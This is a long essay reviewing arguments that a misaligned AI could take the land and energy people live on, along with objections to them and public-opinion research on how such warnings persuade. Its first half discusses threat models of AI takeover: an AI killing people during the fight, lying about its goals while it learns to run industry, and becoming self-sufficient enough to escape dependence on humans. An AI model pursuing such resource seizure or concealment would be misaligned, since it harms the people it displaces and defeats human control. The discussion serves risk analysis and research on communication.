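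Someone could gain from trade and still starve. The hectare that could feed 13 people on wheat could instead power about 70 AI chips, or a little over five chips per person fed. Suppose land limits the number of chips, and each chip earns $1 an hour after all costs except land, including the chip and its solar panels. The chips on one person's share of the hectare would then earn about $47,000 a year. No landowner would grow wheat there for less, so a year's wheat for one person, which sold for roughly $60 on world markets in the mid-2020s, would cost at least $47,000. A human doctor earning $200 an hour could afford it. Someone whose work was worth $20 an hour would earn about $40,000 a year and could not, even though both sides gained from every hour of that work.

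The figures are only illustrative, and land is nowhere near that scarce while the deserts are mostly empty. The figures also leave out who owns the field. A family that owned a hectare could ignore the chips and keep eating its own wheat, as long as somebody upheld its title to the land.

Smith saw this problem himself. He explains in his post that comparative advantage protects people only when AI runs short of something people don't need, such as computing power. If the limit were energy, which people do need, the owners of AI might bid up its price until others couldn't afford fuel, electricity "or even food". He points to two similar cases. Agricultural businesses take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops for distant buyers worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

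Smith doubts that AI will lead to this. Turning energy into computing power requires chip factories, whose cost has roughly doubled every four years, so chips may stay scarce. He also expects most governments to tax or ration AI's use of energy before they let their citizens starve. But when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that readers had missed the conditions. He now says the greater economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", rather than take everyone's job, and he favours laws to limit how much data centres can use. Smith is an optimistic economist, but his concern is now very close to the food-and-energy explanation, and it doesn't assume that anyone has lost control of AI.

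Other optimists are less careful about which resource is scarce. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that computing power will stay scarcer than human labour partly because it will always need "land, capital, and electricity". By Smith's reasoning, the need for land and electricity is cause for concern, because people need them too.

Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun, written six months after Smith's original post, deals with the same principle but doesn't mention Smith. Yudkowsky accepts that trade can benefit a weaker partner. In his own example, with hot dogs and buns, trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive one five hours in 50. But he points out that the arithmetic assumes both partners go on existing. Trading our labour for sunlight would be like trying to get $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo. For the sale to work, Arnault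 would have to want the biscuit and have no cheaper way of getting one.

A superintelligence could probably find a less resource-intensive way to get nearly anything that people make. Our help might even use up more value than it added. One commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this by asking at what price you should accept a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

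That essay's main argument is about force. David Ricardo, the economist who set out the principle in the nineteenth century, compared how two countries fare when they trade with each other and when they leave each other alone. Either country can refuse a bad deal. If England had conquered Portugal instead, it might still have made the Portuguese produce wine, but Ricardo's model doesn't show that they would have been better off.

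Horses could not leave the human economy and support themselves. According to figures from another commenter on the essay, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since recovered to about 6.65 million, largely because people enjoy riding. The number fell because city land and owners' time had become too valuable to spend on horses. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, and by Smith's account they didn't run out of food, since feed became cheaper.

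*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that human labour will keep its value. Unlike horses, people can use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AIs, so they can spend the profits on one another's services. These are good reasons for optimism about an economy that people control, but a misaligned AI that had taken over wouldn't leave the profits with its former owners.

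Soares's imaginary sceptic prefers the example of cows, which people haven't wiped out. There are about 1.5 billion cattle because people want milk and beef. Soares replies that we keep cows only because we can't yet turn the same ingredients into something we like better, and that their numbers might collapse once laboratories can grow good meat. An AI that could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner" would likewise have no reason to keep the original. Even while a cow is useful, it lives on its owner's terms and only until its owner decides otherwise, and few people would want to live that way.

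*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people if they already have some guarantee that it can't seize their property, but trade doesn't supply that guarantee. Smith and Yudkowsky disagree less about economics than they seem to. Smith assumes a government that can order the owners of AI to leave enough energy for everyone else, while Yudkowsky assumes an AI that nobody can control.

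### Who would run the power stations?

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A post on the AI Impacts blog replies that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. Its computers run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its chips wear out after about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Engineers learn much of the necessary knowledge from one another on the job rather than from written sources, and even rival companies have struggled to copy it.

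A superintelligence might work all this out for itself. But its future would then depend on skills it had never tried, and people might notice if it tried them first. It is much easier to tell that an AI is running a chip factory than that it is lying about its goals. An AI that didn't mind dying might go ahead anyway, though an AI with no long-term plans would also have little reason to seize the world's resources.

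One reader complained that the post misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view. Chips that last five years would give the AI up to five years to learn how to make more. If most other users of electricity were gone, the AI would need only a small part of the grid. It might also need only some people, such as chip engineers and the farmers who feed them, and so have a reason to keep those people alive but not all eight billion of us.

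The more serious weakness is that the dependence may not last. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone: a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. She thinks it could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Timothy B. Lee, she explains that such AIs would have the mines, factories and robots to carry on even if a plague killed everyone. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every kind of remote work would already have most of the skills it needed to operate machinery. Robots have progressed to folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, but they are still a long way from maintaining a chip factory.

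The AI may not need to practise in secret, either. Companies want automated factories because they are profitable, so people could build the whole supply chain for the AI and celebrate each step. This is roughly what happens in the deadly ending of *AI 2027*.

The supply-chain objection is a good answer to stories in which everyone suddenly dies next year. It is much weaker against the food-and-energy explanation, in which people lose their farmland because the AI's industry has grown enormously. An AI that could build factories on that scale would probably no longer need people to maintain them. While it still depends on people, they have time, and some leverage if they realise they need it.

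### A very small amount of kindness

The most important disagreement was between Soares and Christiano, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano, who wanted Soares to give quantities, guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay a fast-growing AI by about a month, and that the AI would therefore lose a minuscule share of everything it could ever obtain. If so, an AI would need only a very slight preference for keeping people alive to accept that loss.

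People regularly act on preferences that small. Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and noted that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, being considerate towards fictional characters and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be as messy as ours, and saw no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't care about people at all.

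Christiano wasn't saying that we'd be fine. He gave a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he thought complete indifference was a less likely cause than three others:

- Rival AIs at war with each other might grab resources from people in order to win. A delay of a few days means little to AI as a whole but could decide a war.
- An AI that was only just strong enough to take over might kill people during the fight, or because it couldn't keep them under control in any other way.
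- An AI might want something that happened to conflict with our survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

In the first case, people still lose their resources to machines, so the food-and-energy explanation describes it fairly well. But it leaves out the cause, which is competition between AIs.

Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all, and added a sentence at the top to make this clear. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about "something kinda like humans", but expected it to build its own improved version instead of keeping us. Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also said that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo.

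Another commenter thought the chance of survival mattered for honesty. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If survival is fairly likely, telling them that they will almost certainly die is like a climate campaigner claiming that one missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares rejected the charge because he thought nearly every plausible future after a takeover involved something he would call death. He admitted that, because he was mostly concerned with the future of the universe, he had considered the details less than Christiano had.

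Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that having some human-like values is different from having a weak form of all of them. People who love nature might still want to rid it of parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that liked people might also want to change them. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. They offer these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, of the many ways an AI could care about people slightly and wrongly.

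This is a good argument against expecting a pleasant future, but a weaker argument for expecting extinction. People survive in several of the examples. In one, the AI makes everyone live by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, which would be dreadful, but people would still have food.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to quantify this risk in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees with Soares that if AIs had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive, either because they cared a little about people or because someone else, possibly aliens, would reward them for sparing people.

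Greenblatt gives roughly a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never act on the motive, just as people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities.

After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at about 15% if misaligned AIs take over. Adding the risks from fighting during the takeover and from AIs that want people dead brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%, and he expects about half of all people to die on average. So even on his fairly hopeful view, industrial expansion, which is the danger the food-and-energy explanation describes, accounts for more than half the risk of extinction after a takeover.

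These figures are very uncertain. Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. One reader who accepted his reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing his 85% with that figure raises the chance that slight kindness fails to save people from about 30% to nearly 90%. No experiment could settle which estimate is closer, because nobody has observed an AI that was free to do as it liked with people.

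Even a small fraction of an AI's resources could be a vast amount. Billions of galaxies may be within its reach, so a billionth of its resources could be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI would give that up for a slight preference only if one more galaxy meant very little to it, as one more dollar does to Arnault. An AI whose goal was simply to have as many computers as possible would value each additional galaxy as much as the first.

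### What a speaker has to add

The popular version already depended on an AI that always has a use for more. The objections make its other three premises more demanding than they first appear:

1. **Great capability.** Besides winning if people resist, the AI has to run mines, chip factories and power stations without them. This is probably the premise that time is most likely to supply.
2. **Indifference.** The AI cares so little about people that keeping them alive isn't worth a short delay or a billionth of its resources. Being misaligned isn't enough, since a misaligned AI could still be slightly kind.
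3. **No effective restraint.** No government, owner or rival AI can make it respect people's property or limit how much energy it uses. Without this premise, Smith's taxes and rationing might work.

These conditions fit into a sentence that someone could say over dinner: "An AI that can run its own industry, keeps expanding it, doesn't care about us at all and answers to nobody would sooner or later take the land and energy we live on." Christiano disputes the assumption that an AI wouldn't care about us at all, so the sentence needs the words "at all", though speakers will be tempted to drop them.

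## Do arguments and stories change what people believe?

Researchers have run about ten experiments that bear on whether speakers gain anything by dropping words like "at all." In most of them, people were slightly more worried about AI afterward. It is harder to say why, because researchers usually ask people how worried they are, show them something, and ask again a few minutes later. Some people who give a higher number the second time have changed their minds, but others want to please the researcher or have forgotten their first answer. A control group that sees something irrelevant, or nothing, helps distinguish these cases, but several of the studies don't have one.

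### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

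Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' published list of reasons to fear AI. The eleventh was a control. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

In the main round, 65% of participants didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points. Even that could be luck, since if 175 people had changed their answers at random, they would have split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time.

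How compelling people find an argument about AI has little to do with whether it persuades them. The music argument produced the most embarrassing result. It did badly at raising estimates, as it should have, ranking third from last, but two of the real arguments did worse. Yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

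The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners use it constantly. One reader of the results had a good explanation, which was that participants were told typical experts put the chance of disaster between 0.4% and 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who says 11% and then learns that experts say 5% has a sensible reason to lower their estimate. So the number may have caused the poor result, and an expert warning without a number might do better.

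The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing power that AI gives them, AI helping to develop dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a second species or as a competent agent with bad goals ranked lower. This ranking is shaky, though, because only about 45 people read each argument. If only a third of them changed their answers, each argument's rank depends on about 15 people.

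In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When later rounds left the counterarguments out, estimates went up overall. The researchers did not assign participants to rounds at random, but a split of 21 to 7 would rarely arise by chance.

This looks bad for technical accounts, because an honest one has to mention objections. But the participants saw the objections without replies. Under the argument about competent agents, for example, they read the objection that AI's goals might not be harmful to people, but no answer to it. A commenter suggested answering each counterargument, which might cancel the effect of seeing it. Doing so might also raise estimates more than the argument justifies, since an objection that nobody can answer well ought to lower them.

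### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026 came closest to testing the effect of hearing objections and replies. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising objections, such as whether AI systems that learn from human writing might be easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

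Participants' mean estimate of the danger rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is a move of only one step among the seven ranges they could choose from. Most people, 54 out of 89, stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

| How much they already knew | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
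| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People started with similar estimates regardless of how much they already knew, but the newcomers ended up more worried than the people who had read a great deal. This suggests the newcomers weren't just catching up with people who already knew the arguments. The last row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their estimates.

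The people who came to hear the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were not typical of the public, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who were unimpressed were more likely to leave or skip the second, the average rise is too high. Participants may also have given higher answers after the event out of politeness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* calculates that the data are 3,734 times more likely if the people who changed their answers tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, but the other problems are more serious concerns.

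Soares and Kestin, who were on stage together, also wrote the paper. They report their design openly and list most of these problems. Still, a speaker shouldn't measure the success of his own speech, and someone else ought to repeat the study.

### Articles and videos

Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), a study by Alexia Georgiadis, tested videos and articles that people might come across. It surveyed ten groups of 50 people online, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched a video, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warning, or read an article from Vox, Salon or the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Afterwards, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

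Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. The videos featured Hawking and Elon Musk, so the speakers' fame may have contributed as much to this difference as the video format.

Georgiadis also asked people to list events that might cause human extinction, and counted someone's awareness as raised if AI entered the list or moved up it. By this measure, the items raised the awareness of 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. But the measure doesn't distinguish people who moved AI down the list from those who left it where it was. If AI Impacts had counted its answers this way, it would have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of readers and left out the 15% who went the other way. The average rise from 13.5% to 20.3% includes changes in both directions, but without a control group we can't tell how much of it came from asking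 people twice.

### The number depends on how you ask

The p(doom) people report depends heavily on the form of the question. This casts doubt on an assumption all of these studies make, that people already have a p(doom) in mind and a survey can measure it.

AI Impacts had some participants type a number, some use a slider, and some choose from buttons for ranges such as 5% to 25%. People with buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%", which may have made a very low answer seem acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. A study that uses a slider will therefore record more apparent changes of mind than one that uses a text box, even if its text persuades nobody.

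Answers differed much more when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 2% in a survey of 912 American college graduates, and 1 in 30 million in the follow-up that asked for odds. But the follow-up also gave examples of rare events, including a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes president, and these may have lowered the answers regardless of format. One proposal is to give everyone the same examples and vary only the answer format, to isolate its effect.

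Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list likely causes of human extinction, before showing them anything, over 90% left AI out. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs its own surveys on such risks, puts the share who included it at about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents. It sees an advantage in open questions like this one, because they don't offer a list from which people could pick a risk they had never considered. Yet people who wouldn't have thought of AI will readily give it a probability when asked.

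So neither 13.5% nor 20.3% measures what the Dutch and American public believed. The change between them is more informative than either figure, provided that the question stays the same. But a different question could have shrunk the reported rise of seven points to almost nothing.

### Does a frightening text teach anything in particular?

A warning about AI might give people a new belief about the danger, or it might just worsen their opinion of AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that was designed for another purpose but gives some indication of which effect occurs.

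One study tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people think of it. The participants, 815 Americans after exclusions, read seven or eight pages of news and explanation and had to pass a comprehension test. Some packets described language models or recommendation systems in human terms, such as "how they think", while others avoided such terms and used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control and views on AI's effect on society, and was inconclusive on the other.

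This is mildly reassuring for speakers who worry about saying that an AI "wants" energy. It isn't conclusive, because none of the questions were about whether an AI has cravings or bears anyone ill will, and "wants" might encourage those mistaken beliefs.

To check that reading could change people's views, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a fifth packet, called "Doomsday". It contained published warnings, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there isn't.

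The result was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' beliefs about humans losing control of AI, the danger such warnings are about. The researchers used different statements about control before and after, and with 97 readers they could easily have missed a modest change. Still, the most natural reading is that the packet worsened people's opinion of AI in general more than it convinced them of this particular danger. A campaigner who only wants votes for regulation may not mind, but someone who wants people to understand why AI could be dangerous has more reason to worry.

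An American experiment published in 2025 was much larger, with about 3,000 people. Some read a mock news article of just over 400 words on the harm AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Others read one on its benefits in the same areas, and a control group read only a brief definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the harms article lowered people's expectations of AI in those areas by 0.8 points, and the benefits article raised them by 0.4. The harms article also increased support for federal regulation by about 0.2 points, while the benefits article didn't reduce it.

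These are large effects for a few minutes' reading. The comparison with the control group is a little unfair, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skip. Comparing the two articles avoids this problem, and the 1.2-point gap between them is the most solid result in this area. But the articles didn't discuss extinction, and people answered questions on the subjects they had just read about. In an earlier experiment, support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and 58% among people who saw no message.

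The article on harms also made readers slightly less likely to think that science solves problems, and more likely to think that it replaces old problems with new ones. Most people who warn about AI like science and wouldn't want this effect.

### Victims and stories

Most of the advice to tell vivid stories relies on research about charity, in which people sometimes give more to one named child than to a statistic. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues (2024) tested whether vivid stories also work for AI risks. They wrote short stories about risks including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story.

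Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose 0.06 points more on the concern scale when the story had a single victim. For a sample of this size, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the single-victim story would be the more concerned about 53 times in 100. The effect is probably real (p = 0.016), but it is too small for a speaker to notice in an audience.

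The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, because readers found the single-victim stories more vivid and people who found a story vivid were more concerned. A figure caption in their post describes the single-victim stories as less vivid, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The results in the text show that switching from one victim to statistics lowered concern by way of vividness. If the statistical version had been more vivid, vividness would have to make people less concerned, which contradicts the researchers' finding.

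Three of the four subjects were present harms. The fourth was a fictional story about a future nerve agent designed by AI, and the version with a single victim was the most compelling of all. This suggests that a fictional victim can hold people's attention. But a story about an AI that needs the wheat fields would take more explaining, because everybody already knows what a weapon like a nerve agent is for.

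The research on charity is also less secure than it was. In an older experiment, the effect appeared only with a single victim and seemed to work through empathy. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (2024) repeated that experiment with 2,003 Americans and didn't find the effect.

Wilson's small American test is the only one that compares a story about losing control of AI with a technical argument. Each of four texts had 25 readers, who rated how it changed their concern on a scale from −1 ("less concerned") to 3 ("much more concerned").

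| Text | Average change in concern | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | 1.88 | 4 min 11 s |
| Experts' views | 1.52 | 1 min 37 s |
| A comparison between people and an eight-year-old who has to deal with cleverer adults | 1.36 | 3 min 11 s |
| Literal goals and instrumental convergence | 1.24 | 3 min 5 s |

The story came first and the technical argument last, as people who favour vivid accounts would expect, but differences this large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time. The questionnaire also offered three ways to say "more concerned" and only one to say "less", which makes every text look more persuasive than it was. Experts' views came second here but last in AI Impacts' survey, which is another reason not to take either ranking very seriously.

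Describing a risk in more detail doesn't always make people more concerned about it. *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. reports an experiment that Clearer Thinking ran with 403 Americans in October 2025. All of them read one-sentence definitions of 16 worries about AI, and about half also read a longer description of each with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, too small an increase to distinguish from zero. This suggests that more detail adds little once people have heard what the risk is. It doesn't show that explaining a risk is useless, since both groups had read the definitions.

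Detail can also give people something to argue with. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked with an AI to write personalised simulations of how a distant policy risk could affect ordinary life. One study was about science funding and another was about satellites. The simulations made both risks feel close but changed attitudes less reliably. Many people already had views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and more of them mentioned those views in their comments. Specific details made the scenarios more concrete but also easier to dispute. Scott Alexander made much the same complaint about the story of Sable.

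If familiarity with a subject makes stories about it less effective, stories about AI may work less well now that it is in the news every day. True stories still seem to work. In dial tests by Engagious, an account of the Hugging Face break-in moved people whom warnings from company heads had not. It also led them to talk about *2001*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which lorries come to life and kill people. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted these comparisons. It would be useful to know whether people came away understanding the incident or just remembering the films.

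### Experts are harder to move

Field tried a similar exercise on people who work in AI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

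Only 87 people reached the final questions, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It can't show that experts are impossible to persuade. In the comments, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that the author had drawn a line through some data points and extended it. The experts responded best to Russell's text, the most measured of the warnings.

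There is better evidence that argument alone doesn't lead informed people to agree. In a forecasting tournament, specialists on extinction risks and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, and they exchanged millions of words. At the end, the specialists still put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

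Lay readers in these studies seem easier to persuade than experts, which fits the pattern at Harvard. This isn't obviously good news for the people doing the persuading. Experts have heard both the argument and the reply to it, but a newcomer may shift because the argument is strong or because they have never heard the reply.

### What the effects have in common

Three of the studies asked for a probability, and they make a tempting comparison.

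| Study | What people saw | Who they were | Average before | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One short argument | American public | 24% | 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | An article or video | American and Dutch public | 13.5% | 6.8 points |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | About an hour of talk and discussion | People who chose to attend | 50.5% | 6.4 points |

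Longer explanations may work better, but the studies also differed in their questions and audiences, and none of the figures in the last column is adjusted for changes in a control group. AI Impacts at least had its argument about music as a comparison. The other two studies had no comparison, so their rises are best treated as upper limits on the effect of the explanations.

Among the studies that used ratings, the large effects came from questions that closely matched the text, as with the articles on jobs and health care. When researchers measured a more specific belief, as with loss of control in the Doomsday packet, the effects were smaller or unclear. Hoes and Gilardi, who had a proper control group, found that headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. That is probably a fair guess at the effect of one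 ordinary encounter with the subject.

All of these studies also measured their effects in the same sitting, within minutes of the reading or at the end of the talk. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half the size of such effects lasted. If that holds here, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4, but nobody has gone back to the participants to check.

### A test of the food-and-energy explanation

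Nobody seems to have tested the food-and-energy explanation on the public, or compared it with the ants, the gorillas or the paperclips. None of AI Impacts' ten arguments mentions land, food or energy. The closest anyone has come is the experiment that Travis M. reports, which includes a passage saying that a superintelligence trying to make as much money as possible might have to "take over every resource on the entire planet". But Travis M. reports the effect of the longer descriptions only for all 16 worries together, so the effect of that passage is unknown.

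A good test would be easy to run. Vivid and technical accounts usually differ in two ways at once, because the vivid one is concrete and also tends to leave out the conditions. An experiment should separate these, with four texts of about 200 words built around sentences like the following:

| | Conditions left out | Conditions included |
|---|---|---|
| **Concrete** | AI will take the fields your food grows in. | An AI that could always use more energy, didn't care about people at all and was too powerful to stop would take the fields your food grows in. |
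| **Abstract** | AI will acquire the resources that people depend on. | An AI that could always use more energy, didn't care about people at all and was too powerful to stop would acquire the resources that people depend on. |

A fifth text would use Hawking's ants, and a sixth, about AI and music, would be the control. Each text should have several wordings by different writers, because one bad sentence can ruin the results for a whole category, as it did for mental health in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

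Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size Ward and colleagues found, would take roughly 1,600 readers per text, or 9,600 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their three experiments.

The experiment should measure concern, but its main outcome should be comprehension. A commenter on the post by Ward and colleagues argued that concern is a useful sign only if people have also understood something true. Asking readers to repeat the text would test only their memory. It would be better to describe four AIs they haven't read about and ask which would have a reason to take farmland. The first hates people but needs very little power, the second is fond of people and needs a great deal, the third is indifferent to people and could always use more computers, and the fourth is also indifferent but has all the computers it will ever want. Readers who have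 understood the explanation will pick the third, while those who have only become frightened may pick all four.

Researchers should also count the false beliefs that each text produces. Likely ones include:

- An AI would have to hate people, or be conscious, to harm them.
- Any advanced AI would take all the energy it could find.
- Today's data centres are already close to threatening the food supply.
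- The AI would want human bodies for fuel.
- Experts agree that this is going to happen.

A control group is essential because some people already hold these false beliefs. The concrete texts might well produce more false beliefs about data centres than the abstract texts do, and fewer about hatred.

Half the participants should then read an objection, such as one based on the size of the Sun, and half of those should also read a reply. If concern collapses at the first objection, the text hasn't achieved much, because readers will soon meet one anyway. All participants should answer the questions again a month later. Some should also explain the argument in their own words to a new person, who then takes the same test. This would show whether people keep the argument's conditions when they repeat it. So far, speakers on both sides have only guessed at this. For the probability question,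 researchers should randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, and trust only the differences that appear in both formats.

The most useful comparison would be between the two concrete texts. If readers of the longer one are just as concerned and hold fewer false beliefs, speakers have no good reason to leave out the conditions. If they are much less concerned, defenders of short, blunt messages will have the first direct evidence for their view, as well as a count of the false beliefs that come with such messages. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each participant recruited online. At that rate, 9,600 people would cost about $15,000, and a longer questionnaire and a second session might raise the total to $60,000.

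## Does public concern become a political priority?

A legislator has little reason to care that a text raised concern by a tenth of a standard deviation unless concerned people go on to do something. Polls tend to blur four separate things:

1. Agreeing that AI could end humanity.
2. Worrying about it.
3. Ranking it above other problems.
4. Acting on it, by phoning a legislator, joining a campaign, giving money or changing a vote.

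People can agree that a risk exists without worrying about it, worry about it without ranking it above other problems, and rank it highly without acting on it. Nearly everyone would agree that an asteroid could hit Earth, for example, but few of them worry about it. A pollster can measure agreement and worry with one question each. Measuring salience requires asking people to choose between problems, and measuring action requires some record of what they did.

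### Belief without priority

In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov also asked how likely various things were to wipe out humanity, and 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely. That figure is less alarming beside the others, since 70% gave the same answer for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion.

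Concern didn't rise steadily afterwards. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which only 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race.

In a poll for Yahoo conducted from 23 to 27 October, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% said very likely and 34% said somewhat likely. The combined figure is 53% because of rounding.

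Other answers in the same survey suggest that people didn't mean this quite literally. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24% said both. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought that AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative.

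This is probably partly because the question about AI's overall effect had a "not sure" option, which 13% chose, and the question about destruction didn't. Some people with no opinion may have answered "somewhat likely" to the question about destruction.

The best evidence on salience comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

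That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. So about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding alone could explain the gap. In this poll, knowing whether voters expected extinction was almost no help in predicting whether they ranked AI highly. Most voters who ranked it highly must have had reasons other than expecting extinction.

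People who expect AI to cause extinction may care about it even if they don't treat it as a political priority. They might think it's 200 years away, that nothing can stop it, or that they have no way to vote on it. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, but voters didn't trust either party to handle it. If voters think both parties are equally bad on AI, the issue doesn't help them choose one.

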